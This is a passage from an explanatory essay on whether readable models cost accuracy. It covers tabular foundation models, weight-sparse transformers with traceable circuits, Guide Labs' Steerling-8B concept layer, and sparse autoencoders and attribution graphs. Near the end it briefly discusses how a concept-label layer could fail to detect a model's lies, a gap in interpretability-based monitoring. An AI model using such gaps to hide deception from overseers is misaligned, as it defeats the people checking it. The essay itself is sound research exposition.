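Tabular foundation models are large neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The lender gives the network the records of past loans and a new applicant's details, and it predicts the outcome without further training. It produces no equation or rules for the lender to read. The two best models have errors about 17% to 18% below the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular would be expected to beat the EBM on 98% of datasets.

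These models have quickly improved on the previous best results. When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, RealMLP led with an Elo of 1,569, and LightGBM's gap to the best was 8.3%. By October 2026, these improvements had doubled LightGBM's gap. The same few models come close to the best almost everywhere, which luck can't explain, even though a longer leaderboard gives more entries a chance to win by luck. On BeyondArena, a separate benchmark with 142 tables, the gap was 7.8% for Kumo-Tabular, 17.4% for LightGBM and 29.0% for linear models. BeyondArena did not include EBMs.

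The differences are modest in absolute terms. TabArena measures error on two-class problems as 1 minus the AUC. For a lender, the AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. If the average error ratios held for a lender whose EBM had an AUC of 0.850, LightGBM would score 0.856 and LimiX-2 0.877. *TabTune* (2025) likewise reports that foundation models are two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees such as LightGBM. A large bank might make a lot of money from such a difference, but a court might reasonably accept the lower accuracy to get a rule that a defendant can check.

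The advantage also varies by subject. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. This is evidence against the claim that networks can't improve on other methods when outcomes are noisy, and it comes from the field where Hoadley saw no trade-off. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the same model did worse than boosted trees on two large collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

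A network can also be more readable without losing accuracy, at least on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) adds a sparse autoencoder to a small network, so each prediction becomes a weighted sum of features that short rules can describe. Its average score over seven datasets was 0.809, compared with 0.806 for the ordinary network, 0.827 for boosted trees, 0.758 for a decision tree and 0.580 for logistic regression. But the rules only approximate the features, so the model is less transparent than a rule list such as the one from CORELS.

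Comparisons on a fixed dataset may understate the value of readability. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. Different algorithms were at most 1% apart on any fixed version of the data. The readable models let engineers spot mistakes in the records and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

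### Images, sound and text

Rudin's claim is about data with meaningful features, and a pixel is not one. A column for late payments means the same thing in every row, whereas the top left pixel may belong to the sky in one photograph and to a cat's ear in the next. If we shift the photograph slightly, nearly every pixel changes, but it still shows the cat. A single number in a sound recording gives only the air pressure at one instant. An additive model of such data would have one curve per pixel or instant, and would miss almost all the relevant information, which is in how the pixels or instants combine. Seet and colleagues make a related point about decision trees, which test one feature at each branch and therefore struggle when the features are poorly defined.

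In *Taxonomic Networks*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) built a symbolic learner and a neural one and tested both on increasingly difficult images. Both learners produce a tree of categories that sorts each image from general to specific. The symbolic learner takes one image at a time. At each branch it can put the image in an existing category, create a new one, merge two or split one, and it chooses whichever option makes the categories most informative. The neural learner starts with a fixed tree and adjusts the weights at every branch by gradient descent.

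| Images (ten classes each) | Symbolic learning | Neural learning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| FashionMNIST: clothing | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10: colour photographs of objects | 33.7% | 38.0% |

The neural learner's lead grows as the images get harder. Both learners were looking for trees of categories, so this supports the trade-off argument's claim about search. The symbolic learner needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, but ended up less accurate on the two harder sets.

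The table leaves out a much larger gap, between these trees and ordinary neural networks, which passed 90% on CIFAR-10 more than a decade ago. Even the better tree gets less than half as many photographs right. Both trees work directly on raw pixels. The symbolic one compares each image with an average image for each category, while the neural one adds up weighted pixel values at each branch. Both methods work for MNIST, probably because its digits are centred and similar in size, so a pixel's position is informative. They do badly on CIFAR-10's photographs, where a dog may stand anywhere and face either way. This kind of tree limits accuracy here, and changing the learning method helped only a little.

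People who want readable models for images therefore mostly build them from neural networks. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes a strong form of interpretability by design, which requires a simple model, from a moderate form, which combines deep learning with some readable components. Grote doubts that the strong form is feasible in medicine and defends the moderate one. His main example is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Rudin also recommends such networks for images and says they need not lose accuracy. A doctor can judge whether the comparison with an earlier case makes sense, but cannot see how the network decides that two images are similar.

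### Paying in computation

Readability can also have a drawback when accuracy is the same. Billa and colleagues found that methods that strongly restrict a model's size take significantly longer to train, and they call this extra time an interpretability tax.

*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) provides a more extreme case. Each puzzle shows eight handwritten digits, where a 1 means some fact is true and a 2 means it is false. A hidden list of rules determines the answer, with later rules overriding earlier ones. The system has to train a neural network to read the digits and also reconstruct the rules. It starts with no rules and random network weights. In each generation it makes many copies of itself with small changes, such as an added rule, trains them all and selects one to continue from.

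In 150 runs with 30 hidden rule lists, the evolving system's median score reached about 99%. An ordinary network that went straight from the images to the answer had a median above 98%, so accuracy was practically equal. But the ordinary network needed only 100 passes through the training data, while the evolving system trained at least a dozen networks in each generation, for five passes each. One run took 74 generations to exceed 99%, or more than 4,000 passes in total.

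In return, the user gets rules that people can inspect and edit, although the part that reads the digits is still a neural network. A short list of rules had produced the answers in the study, so a readable solution was guaranteed to exist. The study therefore measures how demanding the search can be when there is such a solution. With photographs or ordinary text, nobody knows in advance whether a readable solution exists.

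### From tables to language models

The trade-off argument is about tasks that depend on a very large number of regularities. Predicting arrests from age and prior offences is not such a task, so Rudin can be right about it without refuting the argument. Results on tabular data show that readable models can perform nearly as well as opaque ones when a few named properties contain most of the information.

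Text does not meet that condition. A model that adds up a contribution for each word, regardless of its position, can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, including every ordered pair would take 2.5 billion terms, and the meaning of most sentences depends on more than pairs of words.

The Rashomon argument does not help with language models, even though predicting the next word is a noisy problem. After "She opened the", the next word might be "door", "letter" or "window". But noise hid the better model in the loan example only because there were so few loans. With 100 million predictions instead of 1,000, the same one-point advantage would be unmistakable, and language models train on far more text than that. The argument also requires a simple model that performs nearly as well as the best complicated ones, and the readable phrase tables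 that Google once used for translation performed far worse than the neural network that replaced them.

People have also already done much of the interpretation when they put data in a table. For example, somebody chose to count late payments and decided how late a payment had to be to count. A readable model only has to combine such columns, while a language model has to find its own features in raw text. Developers could have a network extract named features from a text and pass them to an additive model, much as a concept bottleneck does. The results from tables suggest that the additive part might then lose little accuracy, but they don't measure how much information the named features would leave out.

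## Language models trained to be readable

Developers can try to make a language model's features easier to read by changing the model's design or its training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys five families of such models. The Backpack language model, for example, gives every word several fixed "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A reader can then see how much each sense of each earlier word contributed to the prediction. Another method, codebook features, rebuilds each internal state from a few entries in a learned list, and the entries often have a recognisable meaning. Its developers tested it only on fairly small models.

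A constraint can also make some features clearer and others harder to find. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues changed the function that turns a unit's inputs into its activation. More units then each responded to a single recognisable concept, and the model predicted text as well as before. But they suspected the change had made other features even harder to find.

Two groups have measured more directly how much capability language models lose when they are made readable. OpenAI set nearly all of a model's weights to zero, and the company Guide Labs built a model that sorts its internal state into concepts before it produces each word.

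### Weights that are almost all zero

In an ordinary language model, each unit is connected to thousands of others. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models in which each unit has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The models were transformers, like nearly all current language models. Most had eight layers, and they learned to predict Python code.

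After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero in each block of the network and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight that has been set to zero can return if later steps move it far enough from zero. With so few connections, the network has little opportunity to spread a concept over many units, as happens in superposition. The models also had a separate table of which token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) tends to follow which, so the remaining weights did not have to store this.

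The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to a set with ".add" and to a string with "+=".

The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their pruning program freezes as many parts of the model as it can while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. A frozen part stays at its average activation, so it carries no information about the current input. The size of the circuit is the number of connections that remain.

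They then compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that had about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Freezing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off between circuit size and pretraining loss. When they set more weights to zero in a model of fixed size, its circuits get smaller but its loss rises. But when they increase the total number of weights and keep the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits get smaller and the loss falls, because training has more choice about where to put the connections. They have not yet managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

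### How a sparse model closes a quotation

Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the opening and closing marks must match. The sparse model's circuit for matching them has 12 nodes (units or channels that carry one number each) and 9 connections.

In the first layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. We can call them the quote detector and the quote type.

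The circuit then has to carry this information to the end of the text, which may be many tokens later. Transformers do this with attention heads. At every position, a head computes a key, which determines how strongly later positions will draw on that position, and a value, which is the information they will receive. The head also computes a query for the current position, multiplies it by each earlier key, and turns the results into shares that add up to 100%. It then averages the values, weighting each by its share.

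In this circuit, the key is the quote detector and the value is the quote type. The query is always positive, so nearly all the attention goes to the opening mark, where the key is high. The head copies a positive number if that mark was double and a negative number if it was single. A positive number raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative number raises the score of the closing single mark.

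Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found similar detectors in 2015 and 2016, when they inspected ordinary recurrent networks by hand and identified single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. In the sparse model, analysts can also follow every connection from the opening mark to the answer. The four main components of the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could find such a circuit just by reading the weights, without choosing a task first.

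### A failure predicted from the circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Python lists can contain other lists, so the model has to track how deeply nested the current position is.

The circuit marks each opening bracket, and an attention head then averages the marks by spreading its attention almost evenly over the text. The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above it.

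Suppose that the threshold is 7%. (These figures are invented.)

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 5% | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 10% | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 5% | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 8% | Two | One |

The last two rows are mistakes that someone could predict from the circuit. The researchers tested the full model for both mistakes, and it made them. It also became less likely to close a nested list correctly as the list grew longer and the average fell. Correctly predicting mistakes on new inputs is good evidence that the explanation is faithful.

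Ordinary models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists. They may use the same method as the readable model, although a different method could have the same weakness. In either case, studying a small readable model revealed a fault in ordinary models.

The bracket counter is much harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 units, which have another 1,217 connections. Analysts would probably struggle to trace the bracket counter without a task to guide them. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly readable.

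Researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and worked them out by hand in about a day each. The other circuits are known to be small, but small circuits aren't necessarily understandable to a person. In the harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several units that also do other work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, making the weights sparser would not produce a simple description.

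### A hundred to a thousand times the computation

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered through a block save little time. Another is that training leaves many units permanently inactive. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, but Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

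A sparse model can match an ordinary model's pretraining loss, so at this small scale readability does not rule out a given level of capability, but reaching that level takes far more computation. A developer that already spends all it can on computation therefore still faces a trade-off between readability and capability, because a model with a hundredth of the effective computation will be much less capable.

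One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Training rewards accurate text prediction even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

The researchers tested the bridges on text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they calculated how the quote-type channel would change if the mark had been single. They used the bridge to translate this change and added the result to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

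These results show that the bridge finds directions that affect the ordinary model, but not that the ordinary model uses the same circuit. Both models in the tests had only four layers. For larger models, the researchers suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important topic, such as deception or refusals. That would take fewer resources than explaining everything the larger model does.

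### Can a single weight be read?

The circuits above explain what some weights do in a chosen task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all the text a model was trained on.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function might return true whenever the current token is a number between 200 and 299.

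They scored each guess by restoring the weight only on tokens where the function was true, then only on tokens where it was false. As an invented example, suppose the model's loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0002, the guess accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the guess misses 10%. A guess passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect, misses at most 25%, and is true for no more than half of all tokens. The last condition rules out functions that are true almost everywhere.

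The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a passing description. Drori trained the middle two models on simple stories. Both have the same design, but Drori set about 98% of the weights to zero in one of them.

| Model | Tested on the text used to write the description | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
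| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair of models is the fairest comparison because both have the same design and were trained on the same text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable description.

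Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights had no such description. The test also covers only *when* a weight matters. Someone can know that a weight affects the token after a verb of speaking, such as "shouted", without knowing what it contributes there. For ordinary models, a language model found a convincing description for about one weight in eight, and nearly all of these descriptions failed on new text, which is a reason for caution about automatic explanations in general.

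### A layer of concepts before the output

Guide Labs chooses the concepts before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its method and Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The company offers the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that readability has few drawbacks.

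The method needs text labelled with concepts, and no suitable collection existed, so Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages. Guide Labs grouped the resulting 500 million or so tags into 33,732 concepts, including subjects, purposes and tones of voice. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. In a pilot study, people rated from 1 to 5 how well names fitted groups of characteristic words. The automatic names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

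A transformer's last layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state h, which has 4,096 entries in Steerling-8B. An ordinary model uses h to give every token in its vocabulary a score. For token y, it multiplies h by that token's own list of weights, W_y, entry by entry, and adds the results. Steerling first writes h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' directions, one per concept, each weighted by how strongly the model detects that concept. The part u is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts that have no labels and whose directions the model learns for itself. The remainder, ε, is whatever k and u leave out.

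Because scoring involves only multiplication and addition, the score splits in the same way:

score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

A user can therefore see how many points each concept added to or subtracted from a token's score. After pretraining, Guide Labs limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts to keep the list manageable.

The model could easily satisfy the split without learning anything, by putting everything in the remainder. So besides predicting text, it is trained to detect the labelled concepts, to make u match what those concepts leave over, and to keep k and u from duplicating each other. Training also randomly removes some of the remainder so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

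Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one. It works in blocks of 64 tokens. Guide Labs chose this design partly to show users which input words mattered. This requires comparing the output with what the model would produce if a word were missing, and a model trained with hidden tokens has learned to handle missing words.

### What the scaling runs found

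To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. Madsen and colleagues describe the runs as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50.

They fitted a curve in which the lowest loss a model family can reach is proportional to compute raised to some power. A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster as compute increases. They fitted the same kind of curve to the best model size at each compute budget.

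| Family | Exponent for loss | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 13% | 0.528 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 0.621 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 0.632 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 0.686 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that making a language model readable worsens its performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of scale. The exponents do suggest that the gap isn't growing, since the models with concepts improve slightly faster. But if we extended these curves far enough, the models with concepts would overtake the ordinary ones, and the concept layer is unlikely to help that much.

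The paper gives a better explanation. All the models have the same library of concepts, which makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The library hurts the smallest models most, so the losses fall steeply as the models grow and it takes up a smaller share of their parameters. The exponents therefore mostly show that a fixed library matters less in a larger model. They don't measure how much capability a model with 8 billion parameters loses by having the concept layer.

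A more detailed curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Guide Labs can therefore forecast the loss of its own models fairly well, even for one that used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. Estimating how much the layer increases the loss at this size would also require an ordinary model trained on the same data.

### Steerling-8B against its peers

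Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average scores on seven standard tests before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and on six partly different tests afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
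| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8. Guide Labs rounds the gap to 10%. Steerling-8B beats two of the models but scores 23% below OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average of the five models in the table. The other models all date from 2023 to early 2025, and current models are far more capable.

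The concept layer may not be the main reason for the gap. Guide Labs traced a drop in knowledge and reasoning scores to a training schedule that hid too many tokens, and weak mathematics and programming to a shortage of suitable data. Training on another 150 billion tokens fixed some of these problems. Steerling-8B was also trained with less compute than the other models. Its scores show that a model with a concept layer can reach the level of Llama 2 with less compute, but they don't show how much the layer itself affected performance.

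In a smaller but more revealing experiment, the same team removed the remainder ε from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The loss was much higher from the start and never recovered. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy reached about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

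This result is stronger evidence for the trade-off argument than the scaling curves are against it. About 135,000 concepts were not enough to represent everything the model needed, even though three quarters of them were free to take on any meaning. Part of the loss may come from restricting the unnamed concepts to 256 dimensions of the hidden state to save resources. A less restricted version might do better, but it would also give the unnamed concepts more capacity.

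### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs measures the share of each prediction that comes from concepts as

concept contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) ÷ (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For Steerling-8B, the average was 0.876 before instruction tuning and 0.893 afterwards. The formula counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so these figures don't mean that people can read almost 90% of a prediction. Suppose that a token's score of 4 consists of 0.5 from named concepts, 3 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The concept contribution is 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875, although only an eighth of the score comes from named concepts. The share from named concepts can't be higher than the published figure, but it could be far lower.

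Guide Labs has worked on naming the unnamed concepts after training. Wentworth raised the same problem about unlabelled graphs. The concepts' directions also overlap, as in superposition, because there are about 135,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions.

### What happens before the concept layer

A layer just before the output can show which concepts the model has detected, but not how it arrived at them. If someone asks for 17 × 24, the layer might show that the model detected "arithmetic" and "multiplication", and that both raised the score of "408". The multiplication happened in the earlier layers, and a model that had memorised the answer could produce the same concepts and scores.

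Steerling-8B has 32 of these earlier layers, which hold most of its parameters and are about as hard to read as those of any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim people can understand the entire model. As such models grow, the concept layer adds relatively less overhead, but the readable part also becomes a smaller share of the whole. Guide Labs expects the concept layer to fall below 1% of the parameters in a frontier model.

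Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and separated them better from the unnamed ones. With more training data, the words that each concept promoted came closer to its name. These improvements are in the concept layer and don't show whether the earlier layers became easier or harder to understand.

OpenAI's researchers found nearly the opposite with their own measure. Longer training reduced the pretraining loss of their sparse models but generally made the circuits larger. Both findings can be true, because a model can get better at identifying what a text is about while the computation behind its answers becomes more complicated.

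### Do the labels track causes?

A label in Steerling could correctly name a concept in the text and still explain little about why the model chose a word. This is possible even though each concept adds an exact amount to the score. In normal use, the concept layer divides up the hidden state h without changing it, because the remainder is defined as h minus the two concept parts. If we replaced the detected concepts with random ones and recalculated the remainder, the model would therefore produce the same output.

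The labels are connected to the computation to some degree, because training arranged the hidden state so that the model could detect the concepts and often work without part of the remainder. We have to intervene to find out how strong that connection is. Near the end of pretraining, Guide Labs added the direction of a concept to the hidden state and checked whether the model then wrote about that concept. A language model graded the results for 72 randomly chosen concepts on a scale from 0 to 2.

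| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding the direction produced slightly more of the concept than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. It often failed with less common concepts, and roughly a third of these never became active in the concept layer at any strength, even though the model had a direction and a name for them.

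Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to these interventions, using text with labels on individual tokens instead of whole passages. The scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. The training makes the model easier to control, but it also makes steering weaker evidence of what causes the model's normal output. If a model has learned to write about cookery whenever someone adds the cookery direction, its response does not show that this direction causes it to write about cookery when no one intervenes.

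A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation of how much the concept added to a score would still be correct, but a user who saw only its name would miss the gender bias. Named and unnamed concepts were also less well separated after instruction tuning. The measure of overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86, higher than at the end of pretraining.

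### Two kinds of readable model

The two approaches make different things readable, so the one with the lower price is not simply the better bargain.

| | OpenAI's sparse models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **What people can follow** | The whole path from input to output, for a few simple behaviours | Which concepts contributed to each token at the last step |
| **Who names the parts** | Analysts, after training | A library, before training |
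| **What stays hard to read** | Most of the network outside the studied circuits | The 32 layers that produce the hidden state, and the unnamed concepts |
| **Largest models** | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | About 8 billion parameters |
| **Main cost** | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Labelling over a trillion tokens, about 4% more parameters, and an unmeasured loss of capability |

The concept layer would be more useful than a sparse circuit for finding out which topics influenced an answer, or for keeping a chatbot away from some of them. A sparse circuit would be better for checking whether a model's method will fail on unusual inputs, as the bracket counter showed. But nobody has found such a circuit in a model capable enough to be dangerous.

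The source of Steerling's labels also limits its usefulness for safety. The labels describe what a reader can see in a passage, such as its subject and tone. A passage *about* deception would get a suitable label, but a successful lie looks like an honest statement, so a system that labels only what the text shows cannot mark the lie. A concept layer trained on these labels could therefore miss deception even if it detected every labelled concept perfectly. To tell a lie from an honest statement, an analyst would have to examine the computation that produced it, which takes place in layers that Steerling does not make readable.

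## Reading ordinary networks after training

Developers train the most capable language models without constraints that would make them readable, and OpenAI's bridges from sparse models to ordinary ones have so far worked only at a tiny scale. Anyone who wants to know how a leading model produces a lie or a correct sum therefore has to study its weights and activations after ordinary training.

### A dictionary for activations

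Because of superposition, reading an ordinary network's units one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder instead describes the activations at one layer with a few entries from a learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The encoder weights W_enc measure how well x matches each entry, the offsets b_enc set how close a match must be to count, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The resulting list z holds a strength for every entry, and most strengths are zero. The columns of W_dec are the entries, so the second step multiplies each active entry by its strength and adds up the results. The constant b_pre is subtracted at the start and added back at the end.

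Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it favours solutions that use few entries.

Suppose a layer has only three units, and a token in a French recipe produces x = (3, 0.2, 4). The toy dictionary below has four entries, b_pre is zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same directions.

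| Entry | Direction | Match with x | Offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Law | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Food | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Chemistry | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −3.08 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1), or (3, 0, 4). The squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. If λ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.07 and the total loss is 0.11. The missing 0.2 could be noise or a weak signal that matters later in the network.

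The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped it and kept only the k strongest entries for each token. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries this way on activations from one layer of GPT-4.

The entries in a trained dictionary have no labels, so a person or a language model names each one by looking at the passages where it is most active and describing what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these labels, like the automatic descriptions of single weights, may fail when the data change. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scored well, because the score depended mostly on whether a label covered the right cases and hardly at all on whether it also covered wrong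 ones.

### What the reconstruction loses

Loss recovery, the test from the first section that substitutes the reconstruction for the original activations, is one way to measure what a dictionary misses. The GPT-4 dictionary's score was high, at 98.2%, but the baseline was a network whose activations at that layer were all zero. Such a network can barely predict anything, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

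Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the amount of pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Someone who understood all 16 million entries would still not understand whatever the other 90% of the compute had added.

Most newer figures give only the rise in loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran the substitution on nine open models, six of which appear here.

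| Model | Original loss | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 |

Some networks have a few activations far larger than the rest, which distort what the autoencoder learns. In Qwen, letting the direction of greatest variation in the activations bypass the autoencoder reduced the added loss from 0.115 to 0.065. The same change improved the other eight models by at most 11%.

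Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that an added loss of 0.1 can represent most of the compute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give both the added loss and its equivalent in compute for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method takes apart the weights instead of the activations, splitting each weight matrix into a sum of pieces that each respond to one direction in the input and write one direction to the output. They train the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any given input and the others can be on or off in any combination without changing the output much. The model ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use and needed an average of 205 for each token.

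| What stays switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance for the input | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The relevant figures are 8% to 27%, since keeping every piece does not simplify the model. They are about the same as the GPT-4 result or somewhat better, and they cover the whole model instead of one layer, but the model is tiny compared with GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no other study that reports this measure except the one on GPT-4. In their model, a rise of only 0.13 in the loss corresponds to losing almost three quarters of the compute.

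Bushnaq and colleagues also let an optimiser choose the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces. After 20 steps of optimisation the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions bore no resemblance to the original's. They argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not be desirable. Even so, the result shows that pieces classed as unnecessary can still affect the model's predictions.

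### Tracing an answer through the network

A dictionary lists the concepts in an activation but doesn't show how the network combines them. Yang (2025) makes this point in *Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, arguing that autoencoder features resemble the symbols of symbolic AI but lack a grammar or executable rules. Two 2025 Anthropic papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.), present a method for finding the connections between features. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others as the network produced a particular output.

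Between its attention layers, a transformer has blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The method works as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output. In Anthropic's version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.
2. Put the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The result is a replacement model, whose computation runs through features instead of neurons.
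3. For one chosen prompt, copy the attention pattern from the original model, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. Calculate every feature's direct contribution to every later feature. Between features only multiplication and addition remain, so if a feature has a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to another, it contributes 2.
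5. Discard the weak contributions, and group features with similar meanings.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

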